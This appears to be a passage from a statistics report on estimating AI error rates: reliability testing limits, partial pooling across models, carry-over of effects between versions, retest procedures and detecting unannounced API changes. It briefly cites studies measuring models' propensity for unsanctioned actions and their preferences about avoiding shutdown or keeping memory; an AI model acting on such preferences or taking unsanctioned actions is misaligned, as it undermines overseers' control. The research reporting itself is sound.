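Testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low, as it is for aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A test of one copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would run for 114 years.

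Their one exception is a system that rarely receives inputs but is quick to test. If the system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure would fall to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it would be 16 days. An AI component that reads documents is closer to this exception than to a flight computer.

Suppose a company processes 20,000 invoices a month and wants to show that the model makes no more than one wrong payment in ten years, on average. That is one failure in 2.4 million invoices, so by the rule of three, the company needs 7.2 million runs without a failure. At one second per run, 100 parallel copies would finish in 20 hours. But if a clerk needs a minute to confirm the correct amount for each invoice, preparing the invoices would take about 60 working years. Butler and Finelli likewise note that software testers must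 also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than the run.

A program could generate millions of invoices with known totals, but the result might not apply to real invoices. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the need for long testing. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 took 70 times that long. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

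Later work did not remove these limits. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating systems at its strictest safety level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

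Engineers sometimes hope to avoid such long tests by combining two less reliable systems. If two models each misread 0.1% of invoices and fail independently, both are wrong on only one invoice in a million. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. If the models share one tenth of their failures, perhaps because the same old balance misleads both, they are both wrong on one invoice in 10,000. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs of the pair to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, and about three million to show that it is no higher than one in a million.

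## Pooling evidence across models, tasks and expert judgment

Suppose the company replaces the model behind its invoice reader, and the engineer can run only a small test of the new one. The new model misreads 5 of 250 invoices without a second amount and 25 of another 250 with one (illustrative figures). The second amount therefore multiplies the error rate by an estimated 5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 13. For earlier models, the multiplier was about 2. The engineer has to decide how much weight to give those older results.

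### Separate, common and partly pooled estimates

The engineer could ignore the earlier models and report 5. They then cannot bias the estimate, but it is very imprecise.

At the other extreme, the engineer could assume that every model has the same multiplier and estimate it from all the data. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what makes language models take unsanctioned actions, similarly gives each combination of model and environment its own base rate but holds the effect of each condition constant across them. This makes the estimates more precise but hides any real differences in the effect. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy by 12.8 percentage points on economics tasks and raised it by 13.1 points on geoscience tasks, so a single estimate for the two subjects would be close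 to zero and wrong for both.

Partial pooling is a compromise in which the data help to decide how similar the models are. It has two parts:

$$y_j \sim \text{Normal}(\theta_j,\ s_j^2), \qquad \theta_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\ \tau^2)$$

Here $y_j$ is the logarithm of the multiplier measured for model $j$, $s_j$ is its standard error, and $\theta_j$ is the true log multiplier. The $\theta_j$ vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, all models share one multiplier. If $\tau$ is very large, the results for one model are almost no help in estimating another's multiplier, and the estimates are effectively separate.

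The size of $\tau$ also affects how much each test contributes to the average. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains that each estimate varies around $\mu$ with variance $s_j^2+\tau^2$, so a larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. With $\tau = 0$, a test with a standard error of 0.1 gets 25 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.5. With $\tau = 0.3$, it gets only 3.4 times the weight, because even a perfect measurement of one model leaves the others uncertain.

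Partial pooling assumes that the models are exchangeable, meaning the engineer has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect a larger multiplier for one model than for another. A new model that processes images in a completely different way may violate this assumption.

The same method can pool tasks instead of models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted some statistical models with separate effects for each task and others with partial pooling. They compared these using cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out of the fit, and chose a partially pooled model to calculate risk ratios.

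### Working out the shrinkage

Suppose the earlier models give an average multiplier of 2 and a $\tau$ of 0.3. About 95% of models like them would have true multipliers between 1.1 and 3.6. The new test gives 5 with a standard error of 0.5 on the log scale. The pooled estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\ln 2/0.3^2 + \ln 5/0.5^2}{1/0.3^2 + 1/0.5^2} = \frac{7.70+6.44}{11.11+4} = 0.936$$

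The pooled multiplier is $e^{0.936}$, or about 2.5. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this movement toward the average. The new test gets 26% of the weight because its standard error is larger than the usual difference between models.

A larger test shifts the weight to the new data. The table assumes that the observed multiplier remains 5:

| Invoices per group | Standard error | Weight on the new test | Pooled multiplier (95% range) | Chance of a gap this large |
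|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.50 | 26% | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.2) | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 59% | 3.4 (2.4 to 5.0) | 2% |
| 2,500 | 0.16 | 78% | 4.1 (3.1 to 5.4) | 0.7% |
| 25,000 | 0.05 | 97% | 4.9 (4.4 to 5.4) | 0.3% |

The last column checks whether the new evidence conflicts with the old. If the new model resembles the old ones, its measured log multiplier should be distributed around $\ln 2$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$. In the small test this standard deviation is 0.58, so a measured multiplier of 5 is not surprising. With 1,000 invoices per group, the same multiplier is hard to reconcile with the earlier models, and the engineer should look for a reason for the difference before pooling.

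The small test can therefore hide a real change. If the new model's true multiplier is 5, the 95% range from a test of 250 invoices per group will include 5 only about 10% of the time. The range is correct on average across models drawn from the assumed distribution, but the company uses only one model, which may be an exception. The engineer should always report the separate estimate beside the pooled one.

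Pooling can also change a conclusion. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested whether truncation had a negligible effect on each of nine groups of evaluation results. Analysed separately, six groups met the criterion and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine met it. Pooling is reasonable if the groups are alike, but the three new conclusions rest partly on the other groups' results.

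One remedy is to use a mixture of two distributions, which allows for the new model being an exception. The engineer might assume an 80% chance that the model resembles its predecessors and a 20% chance that its multiplier comes from a much wider distribution, with the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5. The small test then gives a pooled multiplier of 2.9 instead of 2.5. With 2,500 invoices per group, the probability that the model is an exception rises from 20% to 64%, and the pooled multiplier is 4.6 instead of 4.1.

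**Discounting old data.** The engineer can also give old results less weight by counting only a fraction of them. If an earlier version misread 20 of 1,000 invoices and the new one misreads 15 of 300, adding the full counts gives a failure rate of 2.7%. Counting the old data at one tenth, as 2 failures in 100, gives 4.3%. The new data alone give 5%. The fraction is a judgment, so the engineer should choose it before seeing the new results and report the answer for several fractions.

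### Estimating how much models differ

We have treated $\tau$ as known so far, but in practice the engineer has to estimate it, often from only a few models. Suppose five earlier models each have a precisely measured multiplier, and their log multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ is then 0.18 to 0.86. Over that interval, the pooled multiplier for the new model's small test ranges from 2.2 to 4.0.

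Published results give some idea of what is realistic. The table converts the economics accuracies in the study of worked examples into error rates:

| Model | Errors without examples | Errors with ten examples | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7% | 27.3% | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 | 18.6% | 28.9% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 21.9% | 28.3% | 1.3 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0% | 6.9% | Infinite |

The logarithms of the three finite multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.30. Sampling error inflates this figure, but leaving out Claude lowers it. Claude and DeepSeek lost almost the same number of percentage points, so how similar the models seem also depends on which effect measure the engineer chooses.

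*PACE* (2026) found a larger spread when it pooled comparisons of multi-agent systems with simpler baselines. The average log odds ratio was −0.195 (an odds ratio of 0.82), but the variance between comparisons within a study was 0.230 (a standard deviation of 0.48). If the effects follow a bell curve, the middle 95% of odds ratios in a typical study run from about 0.3 to 2.1, so the average is a poor guide to any one comparison.

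Many papers report a different measure, $I^2$, which is the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences and not sampling error. $I^2$ depends on the size of the tests. With $\tau = 0.3$, it is 26% if every test has a standard error of 0.5 and 90% if the standard errors are all 0.1, although the models differ by the same amount. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), which treated 126 configurations of software agents as separate studies, adds that an $I^2$ of 80% could mean that all effects have the same sign but differ in size, or that some are positive and others negative. The engineer should report $\tau$ and the range of multipliers it implies.

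**When there are too few models.** *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation by language models, tried to estimate a separate effect of its conditions for each model. The fits were singular, which usually means the data can't support so many variance components. The paper therefore reports a simpler analysis that allows the models to differ in overall rate but not in how they respond to the conditions. A common effect reported for this reason isn't evidence that the models respond alike.

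Even when the pooled fit works, its narrower intervals may not be accurate. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) simulated data on new words and fitted the same model, with the same priors, to groups of eight words and to single words. Pooling narrowed the intervals for two of the population parameters by factors of 2.1 and 1.7. The paper reports that its 40 simulations can't rule out that the pooled intervals miss the true values too often.

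**Models from one family.** Five versions from one developer may share training data and methods, so they can't be treated as five independent pieces of evidence. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from four families on 84 game-development tasks. Differences between families made up 79% of the variance in ability, compared with an average of 25% when the family labels were shuffled at random.

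Their result concerns overall ability, and nobody seems to have measured whether condition effects cluster as strongly. If the log multipliers of two models from the same family had a correlation of 0.8, five models from one family would give only as much information about the average across families as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, models from different families. The engineer can add a family level to the statistical model, so that each version varies around its family's average and each family varies around the overall average. But if all the earlier models came from one developer, the data contain no information about how much developers differ, and the engineer has to assume a value.

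### Expert judgment as a prior

The calculation above used earlier results as a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the engineer believes before seeing the new data. Expert judgment can also supply a prior. An engineer who is 95% sure that a multiplier lies between 1 and 4, and thinks 2 most likely, can give its logarithm a normal distribution centred on $\ln 2$ with a standard deviation of 0.35. The same weighting formula then combines this prior with the new data. People often give ranges that are too narrow, so widening them is sensible.

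Groth, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, applied this idea to human reliability analysis. They treated a SPAR-H value, which rests largely on judgment, as the mean of a prior for the human error probability. The prior is a beta distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1 and is easy to update. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and after $x$ failures in $n$ trials, $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ becomes

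$$\text{Beta}(a+x,\ b+n-x)$$

They set $a$ to 0.5 and choose $b$ so that the prior's mean matches the SPAR-H value. For a value of 0.01, $b$ is 49.5, which makes the prior equivalent to half a failure in 50 trials. As an illustration, if 3 of 200 trials then fail, the result is Beta(3.5, 246.5), with a mean of 3.5/250 = 0.014. This lies between the prior's mean of 0.010 and the observed rate of 0.015, and is closer to the observed rate because that rate comes from 200 trials, while the prior is equivalent to 50.

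For their case study, they used the four American simulator crews described in the first section. A team at Sandia National Laboratories rated the SPAR-H factors for each scenario, calculated the prior and updated it with the crews' results:

| Task | SPAR-H value | Trials the prior counts as | Crews that failed | Updated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start "bleed and feed" | 0.001 | 500 | 0 of 4 | 0.00099 |
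| Isolate a ruptured steam generator in a complicated accident | 0.167 | 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Stop the coolant pumps and start a backup pump | 1.00 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | About 1.00 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator in a standard accident | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.0001 |

The estimate for the complicated accident changed most, and Groth and colleagues conclude that SPAR-H underestimated the accident's difficulty. The size of the change depends on the definition of failure. Three crews missed the experiment's 40-minute limit, but only one failed by the criterion a risk assessment would use. Counting one failure instead of three gives an updated estimate of 0.214.

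Groth and colleagues also argue that the other three results make SPAR-H more credible because the data agreed with its values, but this is weak support because the data could hardly have disagreed. If all four crews had failed to start bleed and feed, the updated value would still have been only 4.5/504, or 0.9%. This happens because fixing $a$ at 0.5 makes the prior stronger as the SPAR-H value gets smaller, although nobody has better evidence for the small values. They acknowledge that this kind of prior is hard to shift with sparse data on rare events, and suggest trying others, including mixtures. The coolant pump result is also weak because SPAR-H sets the error probability to 1 whenever the time is inadequate, and the team chose that rating using a report that also described how the crews had done.

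#### Priors on the multipliers

Groth and colleagues updated the error probability for each combination of conditions separately. SPAR-H has 19,440 combinations, and the crews' results covered four. Updating one combination doesn't change any other, even when both include poor procedures. Putting the prior on the multipliers avoids this problem, because every combination that includes poor procedures then contributes to the same estimate.

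Kim and Park took this approach in 2019, combining logistic regression on the Korean simulator records described earlier with four sets of prior knowledge. They compared the resulting multipliers with those from ordinary regression and from two earlier publications in human reliability analysis. They concluded that the method makes the results less sensitive to peculiarities of the data and gives a measure of the results' uncertainty, but needs suitable priors and plenty of accurate data.

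A prior prevents the infinite multipliers that separation causes. In the earlier case of a single failed comparison, ordinary regression gave an odds multiplier of 1.5 billion. With a prior centred on a multiplier of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the most probable multiplier is about 5. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 37. Both are more believable than 1.5 billion, but we can't tell from a single failure which is closer to the truth.

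### HiBayES and recent evaluations of AI

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, brought these methods together in a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Their simplest model describes how many of $n_j$ questions a system answers correctly in subject $j$:

$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,\ p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\ \sigma^2)$$

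This is the earlier model with $\sigma$ in place of $\tau$, except that it uses the counts directly, so the engineer doesn't need a standard error for each group. This helps when some groups have no failures.

In their first case study, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It correctly answered 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model gives an overall score midway between the two subject scores. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model's figure, but the better choice depends on how often each kind of question occurs in use.

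The second study compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, with subjects nested within models and benchmarks nested within subjects. The hierarchical model showed clear differences on the same two benchmarks as ordinary t-tests. Pooling changed little because each benchmark had many questions, from 257 to 3,498.

The third study is closer to measuring a multiplier. It estimated how reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model reasons, affected success on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. The models solved most tasks on every attempt or on none, so the researchers used a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary more between tasks than a binomial model does. More effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels and o1 on easy and medium tasks, but had no clear effect for o1 on hard ones. As printed, however, the equation gives each combination of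 model and difficulty its own average effect with a separate prior, so it does not use partial pooling, which would draw the effects of reasoning effort toward a common average.

One of their proposed rules is unsafe. It treats two models as equivalent if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with only five results has a very wide interval, which could contain the intervals of several models that clearly differ from one another. To establish equivalence, the engineer should estimate the difference between the models and check that the whole interval for that difference falls within limits chosen beforehand.

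Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking a prior by simulating data from it before fitting the model. In their first case study, the prior for $\sigma$ is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under that prior, only about one in a million simulations would produce a difference between two subjects as large as the one between coding and reasoning. The prior had little effect on the estimates because the data included thousands of answers, but with ten questions per subject it would have made the two estimates almost equal.

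A prior can also be too wide. Hardy and Kim used a half-t prior with a scale of 2.5 for their standard deviations, and checked that a fit without priors gave similar results. For $\tau$, that prior would have a median of about 1.9. If $\tau$ had that value and the average multiplier were 1, the middle 95% of models would have multipliers from about 1/40 to 40, which is hard to believe for the effect of a second amount on an invoice. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 has a median of 0.34, which gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.9.

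The engineer should then refit the model with other reasonable priors. When Turkel and colleagues used much wider priors for their game-development tasks, the estimated spread of task difficulty rose from 1.50 to 8.04, while the ranking of the tasks barely changed. In 55% of the combinations of model and task, all 16 attempts had the same result, so the data barely constrained how easy or hard those tasks were. That kind of uncertainty makes a multiplier unreliable even when the ranking is stable.

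Cross-validation doesn't always identify the best prior. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) estimated the quality of a language model's answers from occasional user ratings. In its main comparison, a hierarchical model with priors based on operators' knowledge predicted held-out data best and came closest to the true quality. In some others, a basic model predicted the data better but got the quality wrong. Predicting which ratings users will leave differs from estimating quality when unhappy and happy users respond at different rates.

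Other recent work supports using hierarchical models for AI agents. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that a beta-binomial model fitted results on a mathematics contest and a test of tool use much better than a binomial one. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Shrinkage tends to stabilise estimates from small samples even when it pulls them toward the wrong value, so an engineer should also test accuracy. One way is to hide most of the data for a thoroughly tested model, estimate its multiplier from the rest with and without pooling, and compare both estimates with the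 one from the full data.

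## Whether effects carry over to a new model version

When a provider releases a new version of the model behind the invoice reader, the base error rate may fall, and the multiplier for a second amount may rise, fall or stay the same. A condition that never mattered before may also start to cause failures, and an old problem may disappear. Higher scores in a release announcement are evidence only about the base rate, and usually for inputs other than invoices.

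### What a lower base rate does to a multiplier

Suppose the old version misreads 2% of invoices without a second amount and 4% with one. Three possible updates each halve the base rate (illustrative figures):

| What the update improves | Wrong without a second amount | Wrong with it | Multiplier | Added by the second amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old version) | 2% | 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 points |
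| All reading, equally | 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 point |
| Reading of blurred digits only | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 2.0 points |
| Digits, and telling an old balance from a total | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.2 points |

The second amount causes as many extra wrong payments as before, but the multiplier is higher because the new version reads digits better. An engineer who reported only the multiplier would make this improvement look like a step backwards.

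A new version can become sensitive to a condition that had no effect on its predecessor. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. Claude Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 requests. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused the same prompts. In one scenario about a model's own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was described first and 1% when the sure payoff was described first. The order of the options had no effect on refusals in Opus 5, so an engineer who retested only the known causes of refusal would have missed this effect in Opus 5.5.

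### Why a precise average is a poor forecast

Suppose the engineer has measured the multiplier on six earlier models with negligible error. The average is 2, and the log multipliers have a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.3, as in the section on pooling. The 95% confidence interval for the average of $J$ models is

$$\ln 2 \pm t\,\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{J}}$$

For six models, $t$ is 2.57. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because six models give only a rough estimate of $\tau$. The interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.7. But the company will use one new model, whose multiplier differs from the average by an unknown amount. The prediction interval for that model adds the variation between models to the uncertainty about the average:

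$$\ln 2 \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{\tau^2}{J}}$$

This interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.6, so the second amount might not increase the seventh model's failures at all, or it might more than quadruple them. Testing 60 models would narrow the interval for the average to between 1.9 and 2.2, but the prediction interval would still run from 1.1 to 3.7.

Like partial pooling, the formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but successive versions may follow a trend. For example, multipliers of 3.0, 2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3, in order of release, also have an average of about 2 and a $\tau$ of about 0.3. If the decline continued, the next multiplier would be about 1.1, but the formula would give the same interval because it doesn't use the order.

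### One condition, successive versions

Few studies repeat the same change to the input on several versions from one developer. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions. They ran each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, using ten different passages. The table converts their results on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam, into error rates for three OpenAI models:

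| Model | Errors without pseudo-words | Errors with them | Multiplier | Average loss of accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 1.00 | 19.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | 26.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.8% | 19.5% | 0.98 | 10.0 points |

The multiplier stayed near 1, but the pseudo-words still made errors much more common on some questions and less common on others. The last column subtracts an estimate of what rerun noise alone would produce. The affected questions also differed between models. Across the eight models in the study, the correlation between two models' per-question changes averaged 0.00, and no pair showed a noticeable positive correlation. Rerun noise weakens such correlations, so some real overlap may exist. Even so, an engineer who has listed the invoices on which a second amount causes errors in the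 old version shouldn't expect the list to hold for the new one.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 on medical exam questions with one, two or three wrong options beside the right one. GPT-5.2 made fewer errors, but going from one wrong option to three roughly doubled the error rate of both models. The multiplier seems to have stayed about the same across several updates, but part of this agreement comes from the question format. If a model reliably answers some questions and guesses at random on the rest, its guesses are wrong half the time with two options and three quarters of the time with four, so its error rate rises by a factor of 1.5 however many questions it answers reliably.

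Mikaelson and colleagues covered the most versions, testing 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation. Each model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether all the sure amounts appeared together, and whether the model explained its reasoning. They used the choices to estimate the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. Presentation affected this amount less in newer generations, except in some smaller GPT-5.4 models.

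They suggest that newer models calculate the average payoff and act on it, which gives the same answer whatever the wording of the question. If so, one change in how the models did the task weakened several condition effects at once. Similarly, if a new version of an invoice reader began to check its total against the line items, it might become less sensitive to second amounts, noise and handwriting. However, the experiment measures attitudes to risk, and a shift in those isn't a failure.

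### Differences between developers

A trend in one family may not appear in another. Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model in each of seven families, using 21 scenarios that surrounded the gamble with a story or a consequence. The scenario shifted the choices of Sonnet 4 in 11 cases, GPT-4o in 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 and DeepSeek V3 in 5, but it shifted their successors' choices in at most one. By contrast, on plain numerical gambles, the newer Llama and GLM models reacted more than the older ones to the size and spread of the payoffs.

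Current models differ as well. Opus 5's valuation shifted by 1.46 tokens when the sure amounts were shown together instead of separately, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not shift. The measure is a spread, so a larger number means less stability, although the paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model. Romanou and colleagues repeated 12 of their edits on small models from three more developers. Changing words lowered accuracy for all three models. Adding context such as a persona lowered it moderately for Mistral, hardly changed it for Phi-4-mini and raised it slightly for Gemma.

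It is unclear whether models from one developer share condition effects. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models from six families while they played assigned characters. Model family explained 96% of the variation in robustness (a measure of how steady a model's moral ratings are within one character) and 54% of the variation in susceptibility (a measure of how far the character shifts the ratings). With 15 models in six families, randomly assigned family labels would explain about 36% on average, and the 54% was not statistically significant. Because robustness here resembles rerun noise and susceptibility resembles a condition effect, versions from one developer may be equally noisy without having similar multipliers.

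**An experiment across three backends.** In *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, Zhou and Chan (2026) measured how the required output format affects errors on models from three developers. Each model had to send a request to one of four destinations and fill in a short record. The full factorial design crossed three backends, four output modes, two limits on output and two ways of transmitting the answer. That makes 48 combinations, with 324 requests each. The table shows the share of requests that went to the wrong destination, with multipliers relative to the standard mode, in which the model writes the full record:

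| Backend | Standard mode | Mode labelled MJS | Short code that software expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 13.9% | 39.0% (2.8) | 37.0% (2.7) |
| OpenAI | 14.4% | 38.9% (2.7) | 41.5% (2.9) |
| Llama | 17.7% | 46.2% (2.6) | 77.2% (4.4) |

Zhou and Chan conclude that the interaction between backend and mode dominates the results. More specifically, MJS has nearly the same multiplier on every backend, while the short code has a much higher one on Llama, which also produced invalid records in 47% of cases. A company that had tested the short code only on Gemini and OpenAI would have found similar multipliers, 2.7 and 2.9. But with two models $t$ is 12.7, so the prediction interval for a third runs from roughly 1 to 7 and includes Llama's 4.4.

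The study compares models from different developers, so it can't show what happens when one developer releases an update. Its statistics also overstate how well the results would hold for other requests. Several combinations of backend and mode had exactly the same accuracy under all four settings of output limit and transmission, which suggests that the extra runs mostly repeated the same answers to the same requests.

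### Measuring the change itself

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, offers a way to separate a model's own behaviour from its reaction to the test. Researchers use several kinds of prompt, which Hung calls instruments, to find out which outcomes a model prefers, such as keeping its memory or avoiding shutdown. He put 15 outcomes to eight models through five instruments, five times each, and split the variation with generalizability theory. Two components matter here. One is the part of a model's ranking of the outcomes that stays the same under every instrument (0.0279), and the other is the part that changes with the instrument (0.1963). The share that depends on the instrument is therefore

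$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279} = 87.6\%$$

Noise alone could produce a high share, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instrument had no effect. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and exceeded 36.5% in only 5% of them, so noise can't explain the result. The result covers only five of the eight models, because too many answers from Claude, Llama and Hermes were missing or unusable.

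To study updates, an engineer can adapt Hung's design by replacing models with versions, instruments with conditions and outcomes with invoices. The version-by-condition component then measures how much the average effect changes between versions, and the three-way component measures how much the set of affected invoices changes. The engineer must leave out the step in which Hung rescaled the scores for each pair of model and instrument to a common average and spread. That step sets the model-by-instrument component to zero, so applying it to failure rates would erase the change in the multiplier that the engineer wants to find. Hung's simulation is worth keeping because it shows how much apparent change two versions with identical multipliers would produce.

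### A retest procedure

1. Keep a fixed set of minimal pairs from a random sample of invoices. Every version reads the same pairs, so differences in difficulty can't explain a change. The set shouldn't consist of invoices that the old version misread, because the new version would almost certainly look better on those.
2. Make a fresh set of pairs from recent invoices at each update.
3. Run the old and new versions on both sets in the same week, in random order, with the same instructions, software and grader. The engineer has to do this before the provider retires the old version.
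4. Include a small screen of conditions that had no effect on earlier versions.
5. Estimate the ratio of the new multiplier to the old one, and compare it with limits set before the runs.

A model that saw the fixed set of invoices and their amounts during training may recall an answer without reading the invoice. The company should keep the set off public websites, never send the answer key to the provider, and use a contract that forbids the provider from training on the company's requests. These steps don't guarantee that the set stays out of the training data, which is one reason for the fresh pairs.

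Suppose the new version's true error rates are 1.5% without a second amount and 3% with one, but it has memorised the amounts on 60% of the fixed invoices. If it recalls them only from the unedited copies, the fixed set gives 0.6% and 3%, a multiplier of 5 instead of 2. If it also recalls them from the edited copies, the rates are 0.6% and 1.2%, so the multiplier is correct but both rates are far too low. The fresh set gives the true rates in either case. Fresh invoices may be harder, so the engineer can check whether the old version also does worse on them. If the old version does equally well on both sets, memorisation becomes a more likely reason for the new version's lower error rates on the fixed set. The engineer may also have lowered those rates by adjusting the instructions after each retest to correct errors on the fixed set.

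**Comparing the multipliers.** Suppose that on 5,000 pairs the old version misreads 100 invoices without a second amount and 200 with it, and the new version misreads 50 and 150. The multipliers are 2 and 3, so their ratio is 1.5. Treating the four counts as independent, the variance of its logarithm is about

$$\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{150}-\frac{4}{5{,}000} = 0.041$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 2.2. Because the same invoices produced all four counts, the engineer should get the final interval by resampling whole invoices, which will usually make it narrower.

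Testing each version separately for statistical significance can suggest that an update removed an effect, even when the data are consistent with no change. With 1,000 pairs, counts of 20 and 40 give the old version a multiplier of 2.0, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.4. Counts of 10 and 18 give the new version a multiplier of 1.8, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.9. Only the old version's effect is significant, but the new multiplier divided by the old is 0.9, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.3, which includes 1, the value for no change.

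The company might decide in advance that it can tolerate a ratio between 0.67 and 1.5. If the confidence interval lies inside those limits, the engineer keeps the old multiplier and updates only the base rate. If it lies entirely outside, the engineer re-estimates every multiplier. If it crosses a limit, as 1.01 to 2.2 does, the engineer runs more pairs, or runs the full study if that costs little more. Showing that nothing important has changed takes a lot of data. If the error rates are 2% and 4% in both versions, the formula above gives about 9,300 pairs for an 80% chance that the interval fits inside the limits. Fewer pairs are needed if the results for each invoice are strongly correlated.

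Whatever the ratio, a full re-estimate should follow events such as a doubling of missing answers, a clear effect in the screen of previously harmless conditions, or an announcement that the new version processes images differently.

### Updates that nobody announces

A provider can also change a hosted model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, compression, new hidden instructions, and replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou ran several benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT to study how its behaviour changed over time. However, the provider had openly labelled those versions as different, and the method needed thousands of requests.

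In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a much cheaper check. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so a statistical test compares their averages from two periods. In tests on altered copies of small models, the method often detected a single step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating 100 exam questions.

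Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. Nobody has confirmed the suspected changes. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly.

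The method works only if the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. For endpoints that don't, *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that compares samples of the model's text from different dates.

An alarm from either method is a reason to run the retest, but it doesn't mean that a multiplier has changed, because a tiny adjustment to the model or a new graphics card can set it off. By then the old version may be gone, so the engineer needs recent results to compare with, which could come from running the same 500 pairs every month and storing the answers. At error rates of 2% and 4%, one month would contain only about 10 and 20 failures, too few to detect a rise in the multiplier from 2 to 3. The engineer could therefore combine the months since the last alarm and grade all the stored answers again with the current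 grader.

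## From condition effects to an error rate in use

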